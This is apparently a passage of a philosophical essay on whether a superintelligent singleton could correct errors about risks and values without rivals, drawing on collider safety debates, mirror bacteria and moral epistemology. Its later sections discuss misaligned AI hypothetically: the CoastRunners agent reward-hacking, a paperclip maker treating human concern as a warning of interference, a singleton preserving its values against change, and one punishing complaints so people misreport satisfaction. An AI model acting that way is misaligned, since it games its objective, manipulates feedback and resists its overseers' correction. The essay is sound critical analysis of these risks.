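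In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Wit Busza and three other physicists relied mainly on those theoretical arguments and concluded that there was no reason to delay the collider. Their first version also said that some of their limits on the risk, including one of about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that this was no comfort when the possible loss was the Earth. Even after the physicists refined their calculations, their most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, was compatible with an expected 60,000 deaths. The true risk could have been far smaller, since this was an upper limit and not an estimate, but the limit alone could not show that it was.

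Busza's group removed the reassuring comments. Kent believed that the US government had approved the experiment partly because of the paper's first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. So his criticism improved the paper but does not seem to have affected the decision.

### What does survival prove?

All these arguments rely on something having survived, and Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that we have to be careful about what that something is. The Earth's survival for more than four billion years doesn't by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare. Even if they were common, some planets would survive by luck if the universe had enough of them, and everybody who asked how rare such events are would be living on one of the survivors.

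Suppose such events would destroy any given planet once every billion years on average. A planet then has about a 1% chance of lasting 4.6 billion years. But everyone who looks into their own planet's history will find that it survived, just as they would if planets were perfectly safe, so the observation doesn't favor either hypothesis.

Tegmark and Bostrom's remedy is to look at things whose destruction would have left us alive. We could have observed that Mars or Jupiter had collapsed into a black hole, because its mass would still be tugging on the other planets. None of the seven other planets has. At one disaster per billion years, and if the planets' fates are independent, the chance of that is

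(*e*⁻⁴·⁶)⁷ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴

This is strong evidence against a risk that high. Stars more than ten billion years old are evidence of the same sort.

This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble travels as fast as light and would reach us as soon as we could see it destroy another planet. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles were common, few regions of space would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such an event happens to a given region less than once in about 1.1 billion years. Assuming that colliders cause dangerous collisions at least a thousand times less often than nature does, they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

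Kent found a mistake in the original argument. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he notes that an asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, planets that form late are as likely to survive for a given time as those that form early, so when the Earth formed is not evidence about the risk. The argument works only for a danger that would already have been destroying the planet's surroundings before it formed, as vacuum decay would. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in their extended version, which uses the Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent also doubted the factor of a thousand, which would be only ten on the most cautious assumptions.

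Some philosophers think survival can still be good evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still wonder whether they missed on purpose. A singleton that had survived its own dangerous experiments would be in much the same position, since it existed beforehand and could have worked out its chances of dying.

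Even on Leslie's view, a short record proves little. By the rule of thumb from the valve tests, *n* safe trials show that the risk is probably below 3/*n* per trial. If we count each year as one trial, the LHC's record of high-energy proton collisions since 2010 shows only that the risk is probably below about 20% a year. A singleton that relied on its own survival to show that the risk was under three in a million would need a million safe trials. If the risk were higher than that, the trials would probably destroy it.

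### When the safety argument is wrong

So the singleton has to rely on reasoning about the danger, and it may reason badly. Ord and colleagues argue that a calculated risk of one in a billion is only the risk if the calculation is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in either case, so its total probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

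Suppose the argument puts the risk at 10⁻⁹ and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we might still think that catastrophe is unlikely, at one in a thousand. The total is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is about a thousand times higher than the figure in the argument. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, so making the calculated risk smaller hardly reduces the total.

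| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last row is meant seriously. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's safety reviewers, once mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

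The chance that a safety argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. One of the RHIC safety papers relied on about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence of safety.

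A superintelligence would presumably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but it might be less good at avoiding errors like Lord Kelvin's. In the nineteenth century Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. One thing he left out was radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet and which he could not have found by rechecking his arithmetic.

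The hardest number to justify is the risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand purely as an illustration. Someone who knows of no plausible way for a collider to destroy the world could reasonably choose a far lower number, and the total would fall in proportion. Ord and colleagues reply that a low number needs its own argument. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the risks cancel out. This answer is less reassuring for a new physics experiment, because running the machine creates conditions that leaving it off does not.

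They recommend backing up one argument with others that don't depend on it. The LHC physicists did this for black holes. They first argued that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once. They then argued that if black holes were stable, those made by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge and get stuck in the Earth or the Sun, yet both have survived. Neutral ones could pass through the Earth and the Sun, but dense stars would stop them, and those stars have survived too.

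Two independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, will both fail one time in a million. But if the failures have a correlation of just 0.1, the formula for two checkers gives

10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ × 0.999 ≈ 10⁻⁴

which is a hundred times worse. A singleton that wrote both arguments itself should expect some correlation.

The superintelligence could also check whether the same theory correctly predicts smaller, survivable accidents. And it could assign part of itself to argue that the experiment is dangerous, like the "red team" of human experts that Ord and colleagues suggest.

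### Mirror bacteria

Biologists now face a decision of this kind. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same ones. For example, their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists already make mirror-image molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

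In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria on present knowledge. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might not recognise the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat, but the scientists argued that a robust one might still survive and spread if it escaped. They thought making one was at least a decade away. They also wanted work on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

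There are no mirror bacteria to study, so the evidence came from experiments on ordinary bacteria and mirror molecules. More experiments of this kind can improve much of it. An immunologist, for example, can test whether human cells react to a mirror protein without making anything that reproduces. But studying mirror molecules can't show how a living population of mirror bacteria would behave in soil. The obvious experiment is to make some and observe them, but RAND, a US research institute, warns that the first success might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible.

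Since the warning, institutions have mostly held meetings and made recommendations. Speakers at a US National Academies workshop disagreed. Some thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a mirror organism, and some called it premature to settle on measures to reduce the risk. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published in July 2026, proposes that the United States work with China and other scientific powers to make sure nobody creates mirror life. RAND argues that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and then dealing with its harms can't work here.

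KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning in 2026. It adds that British government advisers thought mirror bacteria might be less able to infect normal cells because their molecules are reversed. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* ("Mirror life") reports that US government documents now mention mirror organisms and that restrictions may follow. Neither article describes a binding ban.

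Several of the scientists behind the warning had once hoped to create mirror life. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, the enthusiasm faded when synthetic biologists discussed the idea with people in other fields. This is good evidence that other minds are valuable, though these were colleagues with different knowledge rather than rivals. A singleton that already knew immunology and ecology might not have needed the conversation. But it would have had to apply that knowledge to a project it liked, which took many capable people years.

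### Ten actors and one planet

Rivals might object to a deadly experiment, as Kent did, or try it first and fail, like the ruler who plants an untested crop while the neighbours watch. The 2008 comment applies best to mistakes that ruin one actor and spare the rest, such as a state redesigning its own AI and making it useless without anyone noticing. If a mirror bacterium spread around the world, no rival would be spared to learn from the mistake.

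Rivals also add danger. Suppose ten laboratories could each run an experiment that would destroy everyone, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A singleton with the same judgement would go ahead only 5% of the time. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise whenever any member of a group can act alone, even if they all mean well.

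Independence makes critics valuable, but it also makes the danger worse. If ten laboratories always made the same mistakes, their combined risk would be only 5%. The risk also depends on how many laboratories must agree to an experiment. The table assumes that each laboratory also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe experiment.

| Who has to approve | Chance that a deadly experiment goes ahead | Chance that a safe experiment is blocked |
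|---|---|---|
| A singleton alone | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of ten | 40% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| At least six of ten | 3 in a million | 6 in 100,000 |
| All ten | 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |

A majority vote does very well on both counts. It would do less well in practice, because real laboratories don't judge independently, but the ten laboratories are much safer voting as a committee than competing. A singleton could set up such a committee from differently trained models, as long as it accepted their verdict.

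Anyone with enough skill could try to create mirror life alone. BBC Science Focus reports fears that a terrorist, a hostile state or "even just a curious scientist" might make a mirror cell. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says that the scientists who warned of the danger don't believe anyone is now trying, although RAND notes that some laboratories have stated making one as a goal. A ban has to hold for everyone capable of making one. A singleton could enforce such a ban more easily than a treaty between rivals could, provided that it was right about the danger.

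Competition also shortens the time available for checking. Brookhaven's safety reviewers knew that CERN was planning heavy-ion collisions too, so a long delay might have let CERN get the first results. Compton was judging what risk to take in a war, for a weapon the Americans had begun building because they feared Germany would build one first. A singleton with no enemy could have postponed Trinity for ten years to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

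## Can any experiment show that an agent's values are wrong?

With better measurements of nitrogen, the Trinity physicists could have learned whether a bomb would set the air on fire, but not whether they should drop one on a city. Similarly, a superintelligence with no rivals could learn exactly what its plans will do and still be wrong to carry them out.

### Errors about means, people and ends

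If the singleton expects its aerosols to cool the planet by 1°C but they cool it by only 0.6°C, it had a false belief about the means to its goal. Temperature measurements can correct that belief.

Now suppose the programme cools the planet as planned. The singleton thought farmers would happily give up some rain for milder summers, but they hate the result. The singleton was wrong about what other people want, and experiment can correct part of that error. It could offer farmers land in a cooler district or a wetter one and see which they took, although people don't always choose what they want.

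Or the singleton may know exactly how much rain the farmers will lose and how much they will mind, and go ahead because it wants a lower average temperature for its own sake. If a lower average isn't worth wanting when it harms the farmers this much, the singleton has a mistaken final value.

This last error is hard to expose by experiment. Suppose one singleton wants the global average temperature to be exactly 1°C lower, and another wants large harvests. They have run the same trials and agree about what two possible programmes would do.

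| Programme | Cooling | Harvest in the monsoon region | Temperature singleton | Harvest singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 1.0°C | down 15% | chooses it | rejects it |
| Smaller | 0.8°C | unchanged | rejects it | chooses it |

Whichever programme they run, the two agree on the probability of every possible reading, so even a million harvests would not favour one set of values over the other. This assumes that which values are right does not affect what anyone observes, which some philosophers deny.

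Some values that look final are beliefs about means. If the singleton wants a cooler planet only because it thinks people will be healthier, hospital records can change its mind. We can ask whether it would still want the cooler planet if nobody benefited. If it would not, experiments can do a lot to correct it.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarks that writers on morality begin by describing how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how they ought to be. Philosophers usually take him to show that facts alone can't imply a conclusion about what to do without a premise about what matters. An experiment might show that the larger programme will cut a region's harvest by 15%. To conclude that the singleton shouldn't run it, we also need to assume that it is wrong to ruin people's harvests for the sake of 0.2°C. Hume may not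 have meant quite this, since Sturgeon (2001), in *Moral Skepticism and Moral Naturalism in Hume's Treatise*, argues that readers have widely misunderstood the passage.

Hume also thought that reason alone doesn't give anyone their goals. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. If he was right, a singleton could have terrible values without having made any mistake in its reasoning.

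But a logical gap between observations and conclusions doesn't by itself separate values from physics, since no finite number of observations implies Newton's law of gravity either. As Duhem pointed out, physicists also can't work out from a failed prediction alone which assumption to give up. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, adds that if being rational just means pursuing one's own ends, evidence can't force anyone to accept even the factual claims of science. Someone better served by a comforting falsehood could keep believing it and still be rational in this sense. So anyone who opposes testing values by experiment needs to find some other difference between ethics and physics.

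### The proton and the burning cat

Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, finds the difference in how we explain our observations. He accepts that people test moral principles against imagined cases. The principle that one death is always better than five seems right when a doctor can save either five accident victims or one who is more badly hurt, but wrong when the doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. But such a test compares the principle with our feelings about a story. A singleton could run the same test, but if its values were wrong, its reactions to the stories would probably be wrong too.

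Harman then asks whether we can test moral principles out in the world. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." A good explanation of that thought includes a real proton that made the trail. Now suppose you come round a corner, see children set fire to a cat, and immediately think it is wrong. Harman can explain your thought by the children, the burning cat and your moral upbringing, without assuming that the act really is wrong.

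Harman agrees that both observers rely on theory, since nobody can see a proton in a vapour trail without knowing some physics. But he argues that protons help explain what physicists observe, while moral facts don't seem to help explain moral judgements. If the singleton looks at a ruined harvest and judges the loss acceptable, its goals are enough to explain the judgement, so the judgement is no evidence that the loss is acceptable.

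Harman allows that we might still have evidence for moral facts. Facts about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, but we can have evidence for them because they are made up of facts about individual Americans. Moral facts might likewise consist of ordinary facts that do explain observations. A good watch, for example, keeps accurate time, which anyone can check against the radio. Harman thinks it is harder to find such ordinary facts in ethics because people's interests conflict. The healthy patient wants to keep his organs, and the five dying patients need them. Similarly, a measurement can show that one region gains milder summers while another loses its rain, but Harman sees no precise way to get from such facts to what the singleton ought to do.

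Nicholas Sturgeon thought that moral facts do help to explain what we observe. His test, quoted in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), is that if an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would still have held if the assumption had been false. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) applies this to the cat. In Sturgeon's view, the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. If it had not been wrong, it would not have been cruel, perhaps because the children were stroking the cat, and you would not have thought it wrong. So the wrongness does make a difference to your judgement.

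In one of his historical examples, Sturgeon suggested that strong opposition to slavery arose when and where it did partly because slavery in British and French America was worse than earlier forms. Historians explain events this way, and it would be odd to describe the abolition movement without mentioning that slavery was unjust.

But a singleton with bad values can pass the same test. Suppose it thinks actions are good when they bring the average temperature closer to its target. If releasing particles had not been good in this sense, the temperature would not have moved towards the target, and the singleton would not have judged the release good. The test therefore supports its judgement as much as it supports ours about the cat. Sturgeon can reply that physicists also start from the theories they already hold. But a physicist with a false theory may get an unexpected reading, while the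 singleton gets the temperature it expected.

### Milk for a dehydrated traveller

Railton tries to show that facts about value can surprise us just as physical facts do. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything relevant and reasoned perfectly would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton therefore says that clear fluids are good for Lonnie, whatever Lonnie thinks. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad recovers while Lonnie remains listless, because Tad's wants better matched what was good for him.

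Lonnie could also learn this by experience, if he tried both drinks and noticed how he felt. The singleton could learn a great deal about its subjects in the same way, such as which foods keep them healthy or whether moving to a cooler valley leaves them more content a year later. Railton warns of a measurement problem, because giving people full information can change what they want. A farmer who learned everything the singleton knows about the climate might no longer want to farm.

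But Lonnie was wrong about a means to feeling better, and he never had to ask whether feeling better was worth wanting. For morality, Railton proposes a wider standard, roughly what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. He expects societies to get some feedback about this too, because groups whose interests they neglect become discontented and sometimes rebel. This feedback works best on rulers whom a rebellion can hurt. A singleton that could put down any revolt might notice the discontent but have no practical reason to respond.

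Railton doesn't claim that knowing what is right would change such an agent. He borrows Hume's example of a knave who cheats whenever it benefits him. The knave understands justice well and can tell just people from those who only seem just, which helps him plan his crimes. He can admit that his attitude is unjust and add, "But what is that to me?" A singleton, too, could develop an excellent science of justice, use it to predict where its subjects will revolt, and still care only about the temperature.

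### Learning what to want by living with it

The philosopher John Dewey thought that people can test values by acting on them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he discusses a comic story by Charles Lamb in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then burn down a house whenever they want more. Eating pork seems like a good goal if we ignore the burned houses. Dewey concluded that we can't judge an end separately from the means needed to reach it, and that we should be ready to revise our ends when we see what we must give up to reach them.

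The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a more serious example in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991). Mill's father had raised him on the theories of Jeremy Bentham, who measured the value of everything by the pleasure it produced and the pain it prevented. In 1826, when he was 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised he would not, and was depressed for months. Poetry, which Bentham had not thought especially valuable, later helped him recover. Anderson argues that Mill tested Bentham's theory by living according to it, and that the theory could explain neither his depression nor his recovery. Mill came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

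This is evidence that experience can change what somebody wants for its own sake, and it happened to one person without a rival to defeat him. But it depended on Mill having feelings that his theory had not given him, and on his taking them as a reason to doubt the theory rather than as an illness to cure. Lamb's villagers can learn from their mistake because they care about houses as well as pork; if they wanted only pork, they would learn from experience to build cheaper houses to burn.

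An arbitrary agent need not resemble Mill. If the temperature singleton reaches its target, the outcome is perfect by its only standard, and it has no other feelings that could leave it disappointed. It would also have a reason to avoid becoming more like Mill, because if it learned to care about harvests, it would choose the smaller programme and miss its present target by 0.2°C. According to the Palladium essay, researchers who hoped to build a benevolent singleton wanted it to change itself only in ways that would preserve its values. That safeguard would also preserve bad values if the designers had made a mistake at the start.

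The singleton's designers could instead make it unsure what is worth wanting and have it treat people's choices as evidence. It could then learn a lot from experiment, because its designers would in effect have given it the final value of doing what people want, and many errors about ends would become errors about other people. Experiment still could not show whether doing what people want is the right final value. The singleton would also have to infer what people want from what they do.

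### Why does the farmer stay?

Suppose a farmer earns 100 a year on a drying farm and turns down an offer of 150 a year to move. The farmer may love the place so much that staying is worth 160. Or staying may be worth only 100, but the farmer fears change and refuses any move that brings a gain of 60 or less.

The singleton cannot distinguish the two explanations by trying other offers, because under both the farmer moves for anything above 160. In a perverse third explanation, the farmer dislikes both the farm and money and always picks the worse option.

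| Explanation | Value of staying | Value of moving for 150 | How the farmer chooses | Effect on the farmer of a forced move for 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves the farm | 160 | 150 | picks the better option | loses 10 |
| Fears change | 100 | 150 | stays unless moving gains more than 60 | gains 50 |
| Wants the opposite | −160 | −150 | picks the worse option | gains 10 |

A farmer might stay on the farm out of love for it or out of fear, and would make the same choices in either case. A singleton that wants to help should leave the farmer alone if the motive is love, but might help by insisting on the move if it is fear.

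Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The behaviour π is then

π = *p*(*R*)

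For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An observer therefore can't use a person's behaviour to rule out any reward function without assuming something about how rational the person is. If the observer has to act anyway, whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

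More experiments would not help, because the proof holds even for an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Such an observer could predict the farmer's answer to every offer and still not know which answers were mistakes.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. They find that some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person always wants to do what they are doing, and so never makes a mistake. Either program needs to be only slightly longer than one that describes the behaviour alone. A realistic explanation needs a longer program because it has to include details such as how strongly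 an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Simplicity is not even enough to tell a reward function from its opposite. Reversing both the values and the planner in a plausible account of the farmer, as in the last row of the table, makes the program hardly any longer.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the realistic account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are more complicated than the useless ones. The conjecture seems likely, and the problem of opposites remains even if it is false.

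People understand each other fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that we didn't get all of them from observation. They call these normative assumptions and compare their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, will be enough to infer what people value.

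A singleton that had read everything people have written would know a great deal about our assumptions. It could probably predict that most of the farmer's neighbours would say the farmer loves the place. It could also ask the farmer, but answers are behaviour too. To learn from them, the singleton has to assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want, and both assumptions sometimes fail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed the values people reported.

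### Correcting a reward by trial and error

Silver and Sutton, who want AI to learn from the consequences of its actions, are more optimistic. They suggest that trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward function gradually. Their example is the familiar AI that makes as many paperclips as it can. People would show concern before the AI used up all the Earth's resources, and the system could treat that concern as a reason to change its reward.

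One proposal gives the AI two levels of goals. At the lower level, the AI pursues things it can measure, such as a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. At the upper level, it tries to satisfy the user, whose feedback determines which measurements count and by how much. If someone who asked to get fitter becomes exhausted, the AI can give more weight to sleep and less to steps. People manage one another in much the same way, by changing a target when somebody games it.

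This could work well for a fitness assistant. It would correct many mistakes that designers didn't foresee, and nobody would have to write down a complete theory of health. Silver and Sutton say that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, and that AI systems acting on their own for long periods will give people fewer chances to intervene.

Trial and error without the upper level can make things worse. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course. More practice made it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Its designers could see the problem because they wanted it to win the race, and they could change the reward because the AI had no way to stop them.

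If an AI has two levels of goals, people's feedback can correct the lower goal, but only because the AI already has the upper one. A paperclip maker without that upper goal would see human concern as a fact about humans, and perhaps as a warning that they were about to interfere.

The upper goal can also go wrong. Suppose the singleton wants its subjects to report that they are satisfied, and 40 of 100 farmers are unhappy about the rain. It tries two policies, and neither changes what the other 60 feel or say.

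| Policy | Farmers who are satisfied | Farmers who say they are satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 60 |
| Restore the rain for half of the unhappy farmers | 80 | 80 |
| Punish complaints, so that nine in ten unhappy farmers lie | 60 | 96 |

A singleton that learned from these results would choose to punish complaints. It might expose the lies by weighing the grain or checking the farmers' health, but it would first have to want to know how the farmers really are, and no result in the last column would make it want that.

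People who can't object give no feedback. If the singleton's programme damages the ozone layer for people born a century from now, none of them can complain while the singleton decides on the dose. It would have to care about them in advance and estimate what they would say.

### Would a rival know better?

A rival with different values could at least get in the way. If the harvest singleton controlled half the world's aircraft, the temperature singleton might have to settle for the smaller programme, and the monsoon region would keep its rain. The farmers would benefit even if the temperature singleton never changed its mind. This protection is a serious advantage of a divided world, and experiment cannot provide it.

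But the singleton could easily be the one that cares about harvests, and then a rival that cares only about the temperature could force it to accept a worse programme. Rivals of the kind Brin wants might expose each other's false claims about rainfall, but two honest rivals with different final values could agree on every claim and still fight.

The better side doesn't always win, either. The Palladium essay says that war destroys any commitment to values that doesn't contribute to survival and victory. A society that spends a tenth of its income on caring for the old has less to spend on weapons, and losing a war would not show that it was wrong to care for them. Tivy suggests that the struggle that produced us may be good, in which case we should trust what it selects. But calling the struggle good is already a judgement about values, and Tivy doubts that any formal system of thought can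 settle such questions.

Anderson makes a better case for opposition in a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery. She argues that people with power over others tend to reason badly about what they owe those people, and often take their victims' claims seriously only when the victims and their allies organise and resist. She also sees abolition as partly an experiment, since defenders of slavery had predicted what would happen if it ended.

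The results did not settle every argument. After full emancipation in 1838, many freed people in Jamaica left the plantations to farm for themselves, and sugar production fell. A planter could call that a failure and a freed person who had left the cane fields could call it a success, even if they agreed on how much sugar the island produced, because they could disagree about whether sugar production was the right measure.

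A revolt by tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica at the end of 1831 helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery two years later. An earlier large revolt there, in 1760, had failed even though the rebels had just as good a case, and slavery continued for more than 70 years.
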